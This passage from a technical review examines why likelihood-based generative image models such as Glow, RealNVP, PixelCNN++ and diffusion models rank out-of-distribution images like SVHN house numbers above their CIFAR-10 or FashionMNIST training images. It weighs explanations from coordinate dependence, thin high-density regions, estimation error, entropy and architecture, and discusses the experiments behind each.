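Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can rank images by density in any order. The ranking can be set by any positive, continuous score s(x) that never drops below some positive limit. The change stretches only the last coordinate, by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point, where p(x) is the original density. The new density is p(x) divided by this factor, which is s(x). Le Lan and Dinh also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the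 overall distribution. Fixing the distribution in advance, as flows do with their Gaussian, therefore doesn't determine which images have high density.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the same stretching factor appears in both and cancels. In tests by Kasieczka and colleagues, a flow that could detect a shifted Gaussian signal failed after they applied the cumulative distribution function, while a classifier that estimated a density ratio did equally well in every coordinate system. But a ratio requires a second distribution, and choosing one means guessing what anomalies look like.

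### Pixel values as a shared convention

One objection is that researchers don't choose image coordinates arbitrarily. They store CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the same format and compute every likelihood on the same pixel scale. RealNVP applies a logit function to the pixels but corrects the density back to that scale. Other coordinates would give another ranking, but that doesn't explain why SVHN's house numbers get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images on the pixel scale.

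PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to whole-number images, and relabelling those images does not change their probabilities. Yet it gives higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images in the same pairs of datasets as the flows do, so dependence on coordinates cannot be the general cause of this inversion. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs, but respond that the choice of categories is just as arbitrary, because someone had to decide how finely to divide brightness and which shades count as different.

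A shared convention for pixel values may also be unsuitable for detecting anomalies. The values depend on the camera's sensor, the processing and the method of shrinking the image, none of which anyone chose for that purpose. Changing the scale can change the density substantially. Without the correction for RealNVP's logit, a value at brightness 250 would lose about 3.5 bits relative to one at 128, more than three times SVHN's average advantage per dimension.

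Le Lan and Dinh give an example in ordinary pixel coordinates. They generate an image in which nearly every pixel is one of about 1,000 almost black colours, and roughly one pixel in 1,000 is white. The white pixels stand out to any viewer, because people group the dark shades together. But the probability of a dark pixel is spread over about 1,000 colours, so each of those colours has a density of about 0.001, the same as white. A test for low density would therefore miss the white pixels, even with a perfect model. It would flag only one shade of dark grey, with density 0.0001, that a viewer could hardly tell from black.

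### High density in a thin region

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the fact that models do not generate the OOD images to which they give high likelihood. This is possible because a region can be very dense and still hold almost no probability if it is thin enough.

Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main Gaussian is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The minor Gaussian holds a small share δ of the probability and is wide in only one direction. Its peak density is higher than the main Gaussian's when ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, its peak density is ten times as high, although it produces only one draw in a thousand.

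The number of wide directions around a point is its local intrinsic dimension (LID). It is 2 at the main peak and 1 at the minor one. For images, LID is roughly the number of independent ways a picture can change and remain plausible under the model. Each missing direction can raise the density enormously. Suppose the region around house numbers is 1,000 times thinner than the region around photographs in each of 430 directions. It could then hold only 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of the probability, the earlier upper estimate for house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model, and still be about 2³³⁰⁰ times as dense.

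This also explains why the inversion occurs for simpler images and not for more complex ones. A more complex set of images fills a large volume, so giving it high density would take a lot of probability, and the model would then generate such images. Simpler images fill so little volume that giving them high density takes almost no probability.

Kamkari and colleagues estimate LID in a flow by counting the directions in latent space that the generating map stretches by more than a threshold τ. They choose τ so that the average estimate for 80 training images matches one from a standard nearest-neighbour method. Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its LID is low. They used neural spline flows because their Glow models produced images with visible artefacts. Spline flows use more flexible curves than Glow's scales and shifts. The table gives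 AUROCs for these flows and for diffusion models.

| Training images | OOD images | Flow: likelihood | Flow: with LID | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: with LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.154 | 0.913 | 0.219 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
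| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The strongly inverted pairs improve a lot, and the pair that likelihood already separated does not get worse. CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet stays at chance, as expected if both contain equally complex photographs. The SVHN result depends on τ, and with either of two fixed values the flow's AUROC was about 0.73 instead of 0.936.

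The AUROCs with LID are also optimistic. At each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the best available pair of thresholds. The LID threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect, so the combined AUROC cannot be worse than the AUROC for likelihood alone. Finding the best pair in practice would require examples of the OOD images. The table therefore shows how much information likelihood and LID contain together, not how well a detector tuned only on training images would do.

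Kamkari and colleagues' most direct evidence that high density does not mean membership comes from the models' own samples. A model's density is by definition correct for the images it generates, so poor fit to the training data cannot explain an inversion there. Yet likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.014 for samples from the CIFAR-10 flow against SVHN images, and 0.000 for FashionMNIST samples against MNIST digits. The samples also usually had lower likelihood than real training images, which is consistent with the typicality test's poor results when H came from samples.

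Kamkari and colleagues' account does not by itself explain why the thin, dense regions contain house numbers, when the model could have put those regions anywhere. For that, they point to the model's architecture, citing work by Kirichenko and Schirrmeister on local pixel correlations. They see their account as complementary, because it explains how a model can give house numbers high density without ever generating one.

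## Would a perfect model of the training images make the same mistake?

A model trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers high density without ever generating one. Whether that is an error depends on the true distribution of the training images, which nobody can compute. If that distribution also has high density at house numbers, a perfect model would reproduce the inversion. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that it has no density there, in which case the inversion must come from the difference between the trained model and the true distribution.

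### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues suppose that someone who kept collecting photographs of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of animal and vehicle would never come across an SVHN house number. The two distributions would then have disjoint supports, meaning that no image could come from both. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house number probability zero and every possible CIFAR-10 photograph more than zero, so its AUROC would be exactly 1. Trained flows score about 0.06 on this pair. On this view, the flows assign probability to images that should have none, which Zhang and colleagues call estimation error.

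They concede that the assumption can't be tested. A finite dataset can't show which images its source could never produce, and which images count as possible is partly a matter of definition. For example, CIFAR-10 has a truck class, and a close-up of a number painted on a truck door might look much like an SVHN image at 32 × 32 pixels.

If the assumption holds, it also answers the objection that densities depend on coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh's proof that a change of coordinates can rank images in any order requires a density above zero everywhere. A density of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates, so an impossible image ranks last in every coordinate system.

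### How small the error can be

A nearly perfect model can still rank every unfamiliar image above every familiar one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the training source produces each of a million images equally often, and the unfamiliar source produces 10,000 others. The model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones, spread evenly. Each familiar image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each unfamiliar image has one in a million. This lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0, but it lowers the log-likelihood of each familiar image by only 0.0145 bits. If there are only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the loss is 0.00014 bits.

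This could happen with real images if SVHN's source can produce far fewer distinct images than CIFAR-10's. That is plausible, because SVHN images are smoother, and far fewer combinations of pixels make a smooth pattern than a textured one.

PixelCNN++ can represent a density that gives digits low likelihood and still fits clothing almost as well, but ordinary training does not produce it. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network on FashionMNIST with an objective that also lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits. Averaged over five runs, the AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, about twice the spread between runs. The retraining required actual digits, so the result does not show what likelihood the network would give to other kinds of unfamiliar images.

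Real models fit much worse than the one in the example. The Glow model trained by Nalisnick and colleagues uses more bits than a perfect model would to encode an average CIFAR-10 photograph, and this excess is larger than the difference between its average code lengths for CIFAR-10 and for the house numbers in SVHN. So far, though, better models have still given SVHN the higher likelihood. In tests by Kamkari and colleagues, diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 were as bad as flows at ranking SVHN images below CIFAR-10 images.

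### What happens to the entropy argument

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that the KL divergence for unfamiliar images is infinite if the model is perfect and the distributions of training and unfamiliar images do not overlap. In that case, low entropy cannot give unfamiliar images a higher average likelihood than training images. Kim and Yoon exclude this case by assuming that the divergences exist. Their bounds on the likelihood gap use only the fact that the divergence for unfamiliar images cannot be negative.

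Suppose 1% of house-number images had zero density under the distribution that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. The average log-likelihood of house numbers under a perfect model would then be minus infinity, but the other 99% could all have higher likelihoods than every CIFAR-10 photograph, for an AUROC of 0.01. Non-overlap therefore rules out an inversion only if it holds for most house numbers.

Le Lan and Dinh correctly respond that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the two supports overlap, since a Gaussian has some density everywhere, but slight noise does not bring back the inversion. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and the nearest possible photograph differs from a house number by 20 levels at every colour value. The distance alone then adds 20²/(2 ln 2) ≈ 289 bits per dimension to the house number's negative log-likelihood. For a noisy photograph,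 the total is at most about 4.4 bits per dimension on average, with 2.35 from the photograph and 2.05 from the noise. The divergence is now finite, but it is still too large for any difference in entropy to offset.

Overlap matters only when the noise is about as large as the differences between the two kinds of image. With noise of 20 levels, the same distance lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7 bits per dimension. Uniform dequantization noise creates no overlap, because it keeps every noisy image inside its own unit cube.

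For a model that is very good but not perfect, the entropy argument regains its force. Let the model be a mixture that produces a true photograph with probability 1 − ε and a true house number with probability ε, and assume that the sources do not overlap. A photograph then costs practically H(P) bits on average, and a house number costs H(Q) + log₂(1/ε). House numbers have the higher average likelihood if

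H(P) − H(Q) > log₂(1/ε).

The best published likelihoods imply that the entropy of CIFAR-10 is at most about 7,220 bits per image. The Glow model trained on SVHN gives a limit of about 6,320 bits for house numbers. If these limits were the true entropies, the difference would be 900 bits, and any ε above 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ would cause an inversion. No test on photographs could distinguish this mixture from the perfect model, even though the perfect model ranks every pair correctly.

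Kamkari and colleagues also find it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, but they reject poor fit as the cause, because their flows gave unfamiliar images higher likelihood even than the flows' own samples. This shows that some sources have high density at images they almost never produce, but not that photographs of animals and vehicles are such a source. The dispute is also partly about words, since one side calls a negligible amount of misplaced probability an estimation error and the other calls the same model a good fit.

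### Why no score detects everything

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about detectors in general, including those that use the true density. If a score computed from a single image gives the same value to many different images, there is another source that the score can't distinguish from the original better than chance. They construct this source by keeping the frequency of each score value the same and changing which images occur at that value. Every threshold then flags the same share of images from both sources, so the AUROC is 0.5.

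Their illustration takes draws from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and rotates each one around the centre until it lies on a diagonal line. A plot of many such points would show a line instead of a round cloud. But each point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density, so a likelihood test cannot detect the change. The typicality test also fails, because it uses only the likelihood.

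The theorem guarantees that some undetectable source exists, but it doesn't show that house numbers are one. The sources in the proof produce only images that the training source can also produce. If we exclude every source that overlaps with the training source, a perfect likelihood detects all the others. Excluding overlap is an assumption about the unfamiliar images, and the theorem shows that a detector needs some assumption of this kind.

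The same paper criticises the typical-set explanation for requiring the two image sources to overlap, since house numbers can have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution only if the source of CIFAR-10 can produce them. Nalisnick and colleagues had framed their hypothesis in terms of the model's typical set, and later papers extended it to the data. Overlap also means that no detector can be perfect, but this is a weak objection because the best AUROC would still be almost exactly 1 if the sources shared one image in a billion.

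A better objection is that the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. For 100 tosses, the typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads and leaves out the most probable sequence, which is all heads. Replacing one sequence of 75 heads with all heads keeps the set the same size and slightly increases its total probability, because all heads is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the sequence it replaced. Being small and holding nearly all the probability therefore doesn't single out the typical set. Someone might still want to flag 100 heads, but only by assuming an alternative that would produce them, such as a two-headed coin.

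Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) find a similar arbitrariness in the Gaussian example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is extremely atypical when judged by distance, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 has the usual distance but an extreme average.

### When a worse fit detects better

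Since the best detector uses the ratio of the two densities, a better estimate of the training density alone can make detection worse. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which each data point is a single number. Familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2. The model is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean μ, and all three distributions have variance 1. The results can be calculated exactly.

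| Model mean μ | Extra bits per familiar value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6.49 | 0.921 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.919 |
| 0 (perfect fit) | 0 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.89 | 0.145 |

The perfect model flags values far from 0 in either direction, although nearly all the unfamiliar values lie to the right. Moving μ to the left makes the score depend more on how far right a value lies, and ranking values that way is the best possible here. Detection is therefore best in the limit as μ goes to minus infinity, where the fit becomes infinitely bad. But an equally large error to the right makes detection fail, so choosing a helpful error requires knowing where the unfamiliar values are.

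Even in this example, the perfect model does not invert the ranking, but it does worse than the best detector because the two bell curves overlap. If the sources did not overlap, no other model could beat it.

Zhang and colleagues observed the same effect with images from a known density. They treated a published Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, as the true source, drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller Glow scored 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, while the true density scored 3.45. Yet the smaller Glow had the higher AUROC against CelebA faces, 0.98 versus 0.96, because its errors added more bits per dimension to the faces than to the samples.

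With real data, Li and colleagues represented ImageNet photographs by features from a trained classifier, ResNet-50. They fitted a Gaussian to each class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats the features as uncorrelated and equally variable. The likelihood of new ImageNet photographs fell, while detection of photographs from other categories improved steadily. They also trained RealNVP models of several sizes on CelebA. The models with the worst likelihood detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the likelihood improved.

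The feature experiment does not show whether the original images overlap, because a classifier can discard whatever does not help it separate its own classes, and different images can then end up with similar features. When Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs were almost the same as its features for cats, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537. A mixture of Gaussians is also a crude model of such features, so even the best-fitting one may be far from their true density.

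They also tested a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Its denoising loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, failed badly at detecting close-up photographs of textures but worked fairly well on iNaturalist's pictures of plants and animals. The network often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, even though it never trained on that collection. The problem therefore extends to a strong recent generator, but these results show what such networks learn and aren't evidence about the true density of ImageNet photographs.

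### What a known density could settle

The table separates the claims by the kind of model they concern and by what they assume about overlap.

| Claim | Kind of model | Overlap between the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Every house number ranks below every photograph | Perfect | None |
| Low entropy causes an inversion | Perfect | Required |
| A change of coordinates can reorder all images | Perfect | Required |
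| Every score fails against some source | Any | Present in the proof |
| A tiny amount of misplaced probability causes an inversion | Trained | Not required |
| A worse fit can improve detection | Trained | Required only if the comparison is with a perfect model |

The CIFAR-10 images alone cannot show whether the distribution they came from gives house numbers any density. Suppose that distribution were a flow trained on CIFAR-10. All house numbers together might hold about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability, the earlier upper estimate for Glow. Now suppose it were the same flow with every house number removed. A training set of 50,000 images would almost certainly look the same in both cases, so any training method would produce the same network. But a perfect model of the complete flow would give house numbers higher density than its own samples, as Kamkari and colleagues found with SVHN, while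 a perfect model of the reduced flow would give them zero, so the network would be wrong in at least one case.

An experiment with a known density could still show why trained networks assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images. The existing experiments cannot, because their true sources also assign density to those images. Glow, used as a true source, assigns density to faces, and Wang and colleagues deliberately chose outliers with high true density.

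A better test would use synthetic images from a program that sets the exact probability of each one. The training source would give the unfamiliar images zero probability, so if a PixelCNN++ or Glow trained on it assigned them higher likelihood than the training images, that would be an estimation error. The entropies of both image sources would also be known, so an experimenter could calculate the two KL divergences.

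The experimenter could then vary the entropy and the local patterns of the unfamiliar images separately, holding the other fixed, to see which one the inversion depends on. Training larger networks on more images would test whether poor fit is the cause. If the inversion disappeared as the divergence for familiar images approached zero, poor fit would explain it. If it persisted, the cause would more likely be the freedom that Kirichenko and colleagues identified in their Proposition 1, since training to raise the likelihood of the training images would no longer correct it.

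## What happens when the network changes and the training images do not

A simpler experiment than the synthetic one keeps a real training set and changes only the network. If the network's design causes the inversion, a different design should rank the images differently. The result is most informative when both networks fit the training images about equally well. Schirrmeister and colleagues' fully connected Glow removed the FashionMNIST inversion but fit the clothing images much worse, so the result could not establish whether the network's design caused the inversion.

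### Masks that hide neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They built three RealNVP models that differed only in their masks, each with eight coupling layers and no squeeze operations. They trained each model separately on FashionMNIST and CelebA.

The checkerboard mask leaves a changed pixel's neighbours visible. The horizontal mask hides nearly all of them, but successive layers can still pass information between the two halves of the image by co-adaptation.

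The cycle mask also obstructs this. It divides the image into quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant using only the previous one in the cycle. Information about a quadrant has to pass through four layers before it can help predict that quadrant, compared with two under the horizontal mask.

With the checkerboard mask, MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers got higher likelihoods than the familiar images, as expected. The horizontal mask improved the ranking of the familiar images, but the unfamiliar ones still had higher likelihoods on average. With the cycle mask, clothes got higher likelihoods than digits on average, but faces still got slightly lower likelihoods than house numbers.

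The cycle mask also weakens the flow. Each layer changes only a quarter of the image, so eight layers change every pixel twice, rather than the four times they would if each layer changed half. Kirichenko and colleagues published histograms of the likelihoods but no averages in bits per dimension, so it is hard to tell how much the cycle mask worsens the fit.

### Bottlenecks inside the coupling layers

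For their other change, they kept the masks the same and restricted the networks that compute the scales and shifts. They inserted two fully connected layers in the middle of each network, one that reduces the features to l numbers and one that expands them again. They also left out RealNVP's extra skip connections to the output, which could have carried detail around the bottleneck.

At full resolution, a coupling layer changes half of a FashionMNIST image's 784 pixels. With l = 10, the network has to compute 392 scales and 392 shifts from ten numbers. Ten numbers may be enough to describe a shirt's general shape and brightness, but not to copy each hidden pixel's value from its neighbours.

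| Change to RealNVP | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None (checkerboard) | Digits higher | House numbers higher |
| Horizontal mask | Digits higher, ranking improved | House numbers higher, ranking improved |
| Cycle mask | Clothes higher on average | House numbers slightly higher |
| Wide bottleneck (100 for clothes, 150 for faces) | Clothes higher, with more overlap | House numbers higher |
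| Narrower bottlenecks (50 and 10 for clothes, 80 and 30 for faces) | Clothes much higher | House numbers still slightly higher at best |

The flow with ten numbers could no longer accurately predict the masked pixels of a digit. In its middle layers, the scales and shifts computed for a digit looked like clothing. The network was filling in what it had learned from FashionMNIST instead of copying the digit.

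According to Kirichenko and colleagues, narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of the digits but left that of the clothes unchanged. This is the best evidence so far for the architecture view, because the network was never trained on digits and apparently fit the clothes as well as before, yet it needed many more bits to encode the digits.

Nalisnick's Glow models provide an estimate of the extra bits needed to rank digits below clothes. The model trained on clothes used 2.958 bits per dimension for clothes, and the one trained on digits used 1.262 for digits. A flow that fits clothes equally well and ranks digits below them on average must therefore use at least 1.696 more bits per dimension for digits than the digit-trained model, or about 1,330 more bits per image. The ordinary Glow trained on clothes used about 450 more.

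The result for faces is weaker. A narrower bottleneck improved the ranking, but even the best version gave house numbers slightly higher likelihood than faces. This may be because many house-number images are so smooth that a few values describe them fairly well, whereas handwritten digits have sharp strokes. Kirichenko and colleagues did not try the masks or bottlenecks on CIFAR-10, the training set in the best-known inversion.

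They printed samples from each modified flow but did not measure sample quality. They concluded more generally that the properties that help flows generate realistic images can hurt detection. If so, a flow that detects digits better may also produce worse images, and designers who optimise for likelihood and sample quality would have little reason to choose it.

Wang and colleagues found similar results for variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They compared codes of 64 and 512 numbers. Against SVHN, the shorter code raised the AUROC from 0.04 to 0.09 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.09 to 0.26 for models trained on CelebA. The shorter code did better on five of the six dataset pairs tested, but all the inversions remained.

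### Training against known outliers

Kirichenko and colleagues also kept RealNVP's design and changed its training objective to

average log p(x) over training images − average log p(x) over outliers with log p(x) > c.

The first term raises the likelihood of the training images, and the second lowers the likelihood of a chosen set of outliers. The threshold c keeps the program from lowering the outliers' likelihood without limit. For colour images, c was −100,000, far below the average log-likelihood of roughly −7,400 (natural log) that RealNVP gives CIFAR-10 photographs.

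This separated every pair they tried, including CIFAR-10 from SVHN and FashionMNIST from MNIST, in both directions. The separation did not extend to a third dataset. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from faces gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. The second result is weaker evidence, because even an ordinary RealNVP can barely separate CIFAR-10 from faces.

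Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had more success with a broader set of outliers, 80 Million Tiny Images. They raised PixelCNN++'s likelihood for CIFAR-10 and lowered it for the outliers. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, CIFAR-10 then had higher likelihood than every other benchmark dataset. The breadth of the outlier set probably explains the difference, since lowering the likelihood of one narrow dataset can teach the network to recognise that dataset and little else.

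How well a classifier detects unfamiliar images also depends on the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, unfamiliar class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. In another test, training a CIFAR-10 classifier against a broad set of outliers improved detection of most unfamiliar datasets but not of MNIST.

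These experiments show that RealNVP and PixelCNN++ can represent a density that gives house numbers low likelihood, so nothing in their layers makes the inversion unavoidable. But the new objective also adds information about which other images should get low likelihood, and the CIFAR-10 photographs do not contain that information. Its success fits the architecture view, in which the extra term overrides a bias, and it fits the data view equally well, because the network no longer learns from the training images alone. The result therefore does not show which view correctly explains the inversion.

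### Models without coupling layers

If coupling layers were the main cause, models without them should invert much less or not at all. PixelCNN++ has no coupling layers, and its AUROCs are only slightly higher than those of RealNVP and Glow, which counts against this explanation. Diffusion models also lack coupling layers, so they provide another test. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) trained one on CIFAR-10 and ranked images by the usual lower bound on the likelihood. The table compares it with other models trained on the same photographs.

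| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | How it assigns a likelihood | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate Gaussian | Means and covariances of the pixels | 0.02 |
| Variational autoencoder | Bound based on a compressed code | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| RealNVP and Glow | Coupling layers | 0.06 |
| Diffusion | Bound based on removing noise | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| PixelCNN++ | One pixel after another | 0.08 to 0.16 |
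| Flow matching | Continuous path from image to noise | 0.11 |

All of these models assign higher likelihood to most house-number images than to most photographs. Coupling-layer co-adaptation may well strengthen this inversion in RealNVP and Glow, but it cannot be the general cause. The differences within the table are too small to support strong conclusions, because the researchers used different training settings and sometimes different reference images.

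The flow-matching model from Bomatter and colleagues differs more from RealNVP than the other flows do. Its network gives a direction of movement for every point in the space of images, without masks or a split between changed and unchanged values. Following these directions continuously transforms an image into Gaussian noise. The program draws a noise sample Z and a training image X, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict X − Z from that point. The continuous change-of-variables formula gives the likelihood.

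Training minimises the squared error of these predictions and does not directly maximise the likelihood, but the results still follow the same pattern, including an inversion. A model trained on CelebA had an AUROC of 0.179 against SVHN, while models trained on SVHN scored 0.980 against CIFAR-10 and 0.999 against CelebA. A model trained on CIFAR-10 was at chance against CelebA, with 0.496.

Bomatter and colleagues also found that when the flow mapped an image to noise, large patches of constant background remained visible in the noise, even for CIFAR-10 images. They suspect the cause is the UNet, the convolutional network that computed the flow's directions. Kirichenko's RealNVP similarly left visible edges in its codes.

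### Where the error lies in a diffusion model

A diffusion model's likelihood bound adds up errors over many noise levels, so researchers can see at which levels the unfamiliar images score better. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, measured how well a network predicts the added noise at each level.

With a model trained on FashionMNIST, digits had the smaller error at low noise and clothes had the smaller error at high noise. At low noise, the network has to distinguish the noise from fine detail, which is easy on a digit's flat black background. At high noise, it has to rely on the overall shape, so training on clothes helps. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers had a smaller average error across the noise levels than CIFAR-10 images did, so including high noise levels did not correct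 the ranking.

Goodier and Campbell report AUROCs that do not fit these curves. Using the total error as the score, they get 0.941 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.784 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, which would mean no inversion in either case. Their total error differs from the standard bound in that it uses absolute errors instead of squared ones and gives the noisiest level three times the weight of the cleanest.

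The weights could explain the FashionMNIST figure, because the high noise levels favour clothes. They cannot easily explain the house-number figure. If house numbers have the smaller average error at every level, they also have the smaller weighted average for any positive weights. Reversing the score would turn the two AUROCs into 0.059 and 0.216, close to the 0.064 and 0.240 that Kamkari and colleagues measured with their own diffusion models. A reversed sign is therefore a possible explanation, but only a rerun could confirm it. Until then, 0.941 is weak evidence that diffusion models avoid the problem.

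### Energy-based models

The most interesting exception is a family that does not compute a likelihood from pixel predictions or an invertible map. An energy-based model has a network that takes a whole image and outputs a single number, the energy E(x). The density is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. Z is impractical to compute for images, but it is the same for all of them, so the energy alone is enough to rank them.

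Du and Mordatch, and separately Grathwohl and co-authors, reported in 2019 that energy-based models gave lower likelihood to the images that other models rank too high. If the result is sound, training on the same photographs does not produce the inversion in every kind of model, which supports the architecture explanation. But calculating bits per dimension requires the normalizing constant Z, which is unknown for these models, so there is no direct way to check whether they fit CIFAR-10 as well as Glow does.

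Wang and colleagues tested whether the densities are accurate by training Du and Mordatch's energy-based model alongside PixelCNN++ in an experiment with images from a variational autoencoder, where the outliers have the higher true density. The energy-based model also ranked the outliers higher, but it understated their density, and its scores for outliers and ordinary images overlapped much more than the true densities did.

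Wang and colleagues suggest that inductive bias outweighs the data in regions where a model has seen few images. An energy-based model might therefore give house numbers low likelihood because of its own bias rather than a better estimate of their density. They could not run the test in reverse, with an energy-based model as the true source, because generating images from one relies on ad hoc shortcuts, such as stopping sampling early. The exception still shows that a different design and training method can change the ranking, but not which ranking is right.

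### Transformer flows

Apparently no one has published a test of whether TarFlow or its successors give house numbers higher likelihood than photographs. Such a test would be useful because TarFlow fits images far better than Glow without using coupling layers. The test should use a version of TarFlow trained with ordinary dequantization noise.

The closest evidence suggests that using a transformer would not by itself solve the problem. The pixel-predicting transformer iGPT ranks CIFAR-10 images much as PixelCNN++ does, and the diffusion transformer tested by Li and colleagues failed on close-up photographs of textures. However, these models are not flows, and the results don't cover images of house numbers.

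### What a failure shared by so many models can mean

The models may share a bias towards local prediction, since PixelCNN++, RealNVP, Glow and the UNet all use convolutions. What a diffusion model learns can also apply to unfamiliar images. Heng and colleagues found that models trained only on ImageNet or only on CelebA could map images from datasets they were not trained on approximately to Gaussian noise, although some of the results kept features of the original image.

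The multivariate Gaussian is hard to reconcile with this reading, because its form does not depend on which pixels are close together. If someone shuffled the pixel positions in every image in the same way and refitted the Gaussian, every image would get exactly the same likelihood. Any use it makes of neighbouring pixels must therefore come from the covariances in the photographs. It still has the strongest inversion in the table, so a built-in preference for nearby pixels is not necessary to produce one.

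The Gaussian captures only how pairs of values vary together, and it fits CIFAR-10 poorly, at 4.70 bits per dimension. Its failure shows that the simplest statistics of the photographs are enough to produce an inversion, but a model that also captured the rest of their structure might not produce one.

In the bottleneck experiment, restricting the inner networks removed the inversion while leaving the fit to FashionMNIST unchanged, so those images alone do not force the inversion on every flow that fits them reasonably well. The results are compatible if both the training images and the model's design matter. On this account, photographs contain local regularities that also hold in house numbers and digits, and the inversion appears when a model's design lets it use them on images it has never seen. Unrelated designs would fail alike because using those regularities is the easiest way to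 raise the likelihood.

A bottlenecked flow trained on CIFAR-10 would be a harder test of this. If it fit CIFAR-10 as well as Nalisnick's Glow did, it would have to waste at least 1.4 bits per dimension on house numbers to remove the inversion, about four times the minimum for that Glow. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a bottleneck on only one kind of colour image, faces, and the likelihood of faces never quite exceeded that of house numbers.

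## What happens when the inputs change and the network does not

If SVHN images of house numbers get high likelihood because they are simple, making them less simple should lower their likelihood under the same trained flow. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding noise to the images. Other researchers trained flows on features that another network computes from an image, or on tables of measurements, instead of on pixels.

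### Noise on the house numbers

Kim and Yoon trained one Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on CelebA. They then added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and left the familiar images clean. The CIFAR-10 model's AUROC rose from below 0.1 to nearly 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, which is only 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels. The CelebA model behaved similarly.

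They explain the rise with a lower bound. It starts from the entropy decomposition and drops the KL divergence for unfamiliar images, which cannot be negative. It then applies the entropy power inequality, which sets a minimum for the entropy of a sum of two independent variables. In bits per colour value, the result is

bits for noisy unfamiliar images − bits for familiar images ≥ ½ log₂(2²ʰ + 2πeσ²) − b

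where h is the entropy of the unfamiliar images before the noise, σ is the noise in brightness levels, and b is the average number of bits the model uses for a familiar image.

For Nalisnick's CIFAR-10 Glow, b is 3.464, and h for SVHN is at most about 2.057. Without noise, the bound is no higher than −1.41, well below zero, so SVHN can have the higher average likelihood. At a noise level of 2.7, the σ term alone raises the bound to zero, whatever the value of h. SVHN cannot have the higher average likelihood above that level, which is close to where the measured AUROC approaches 1.

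The agreement supports the data view less than it seems to. Encoding the noise alone takes about 3.46 bits per value, so the bound holds for any density model and any underlying picture. CIFAR-10 photographs with the same noise would need at least that many bits per value, and would probably also rank below clean photographs in likelihood. Showing that low entropy gave the house numbers their advantage would require comparing the two datasets with equal noise added to both.

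The bound also allows the averages to be equal, so an AUROC near 1 means that Glow's code lengths for noisy house-number images are well above the minimum. A likely reason is that a flow trained on clean images predicts smooth patches very precisely, so even weak noise in them lowers the likelihood sharply.

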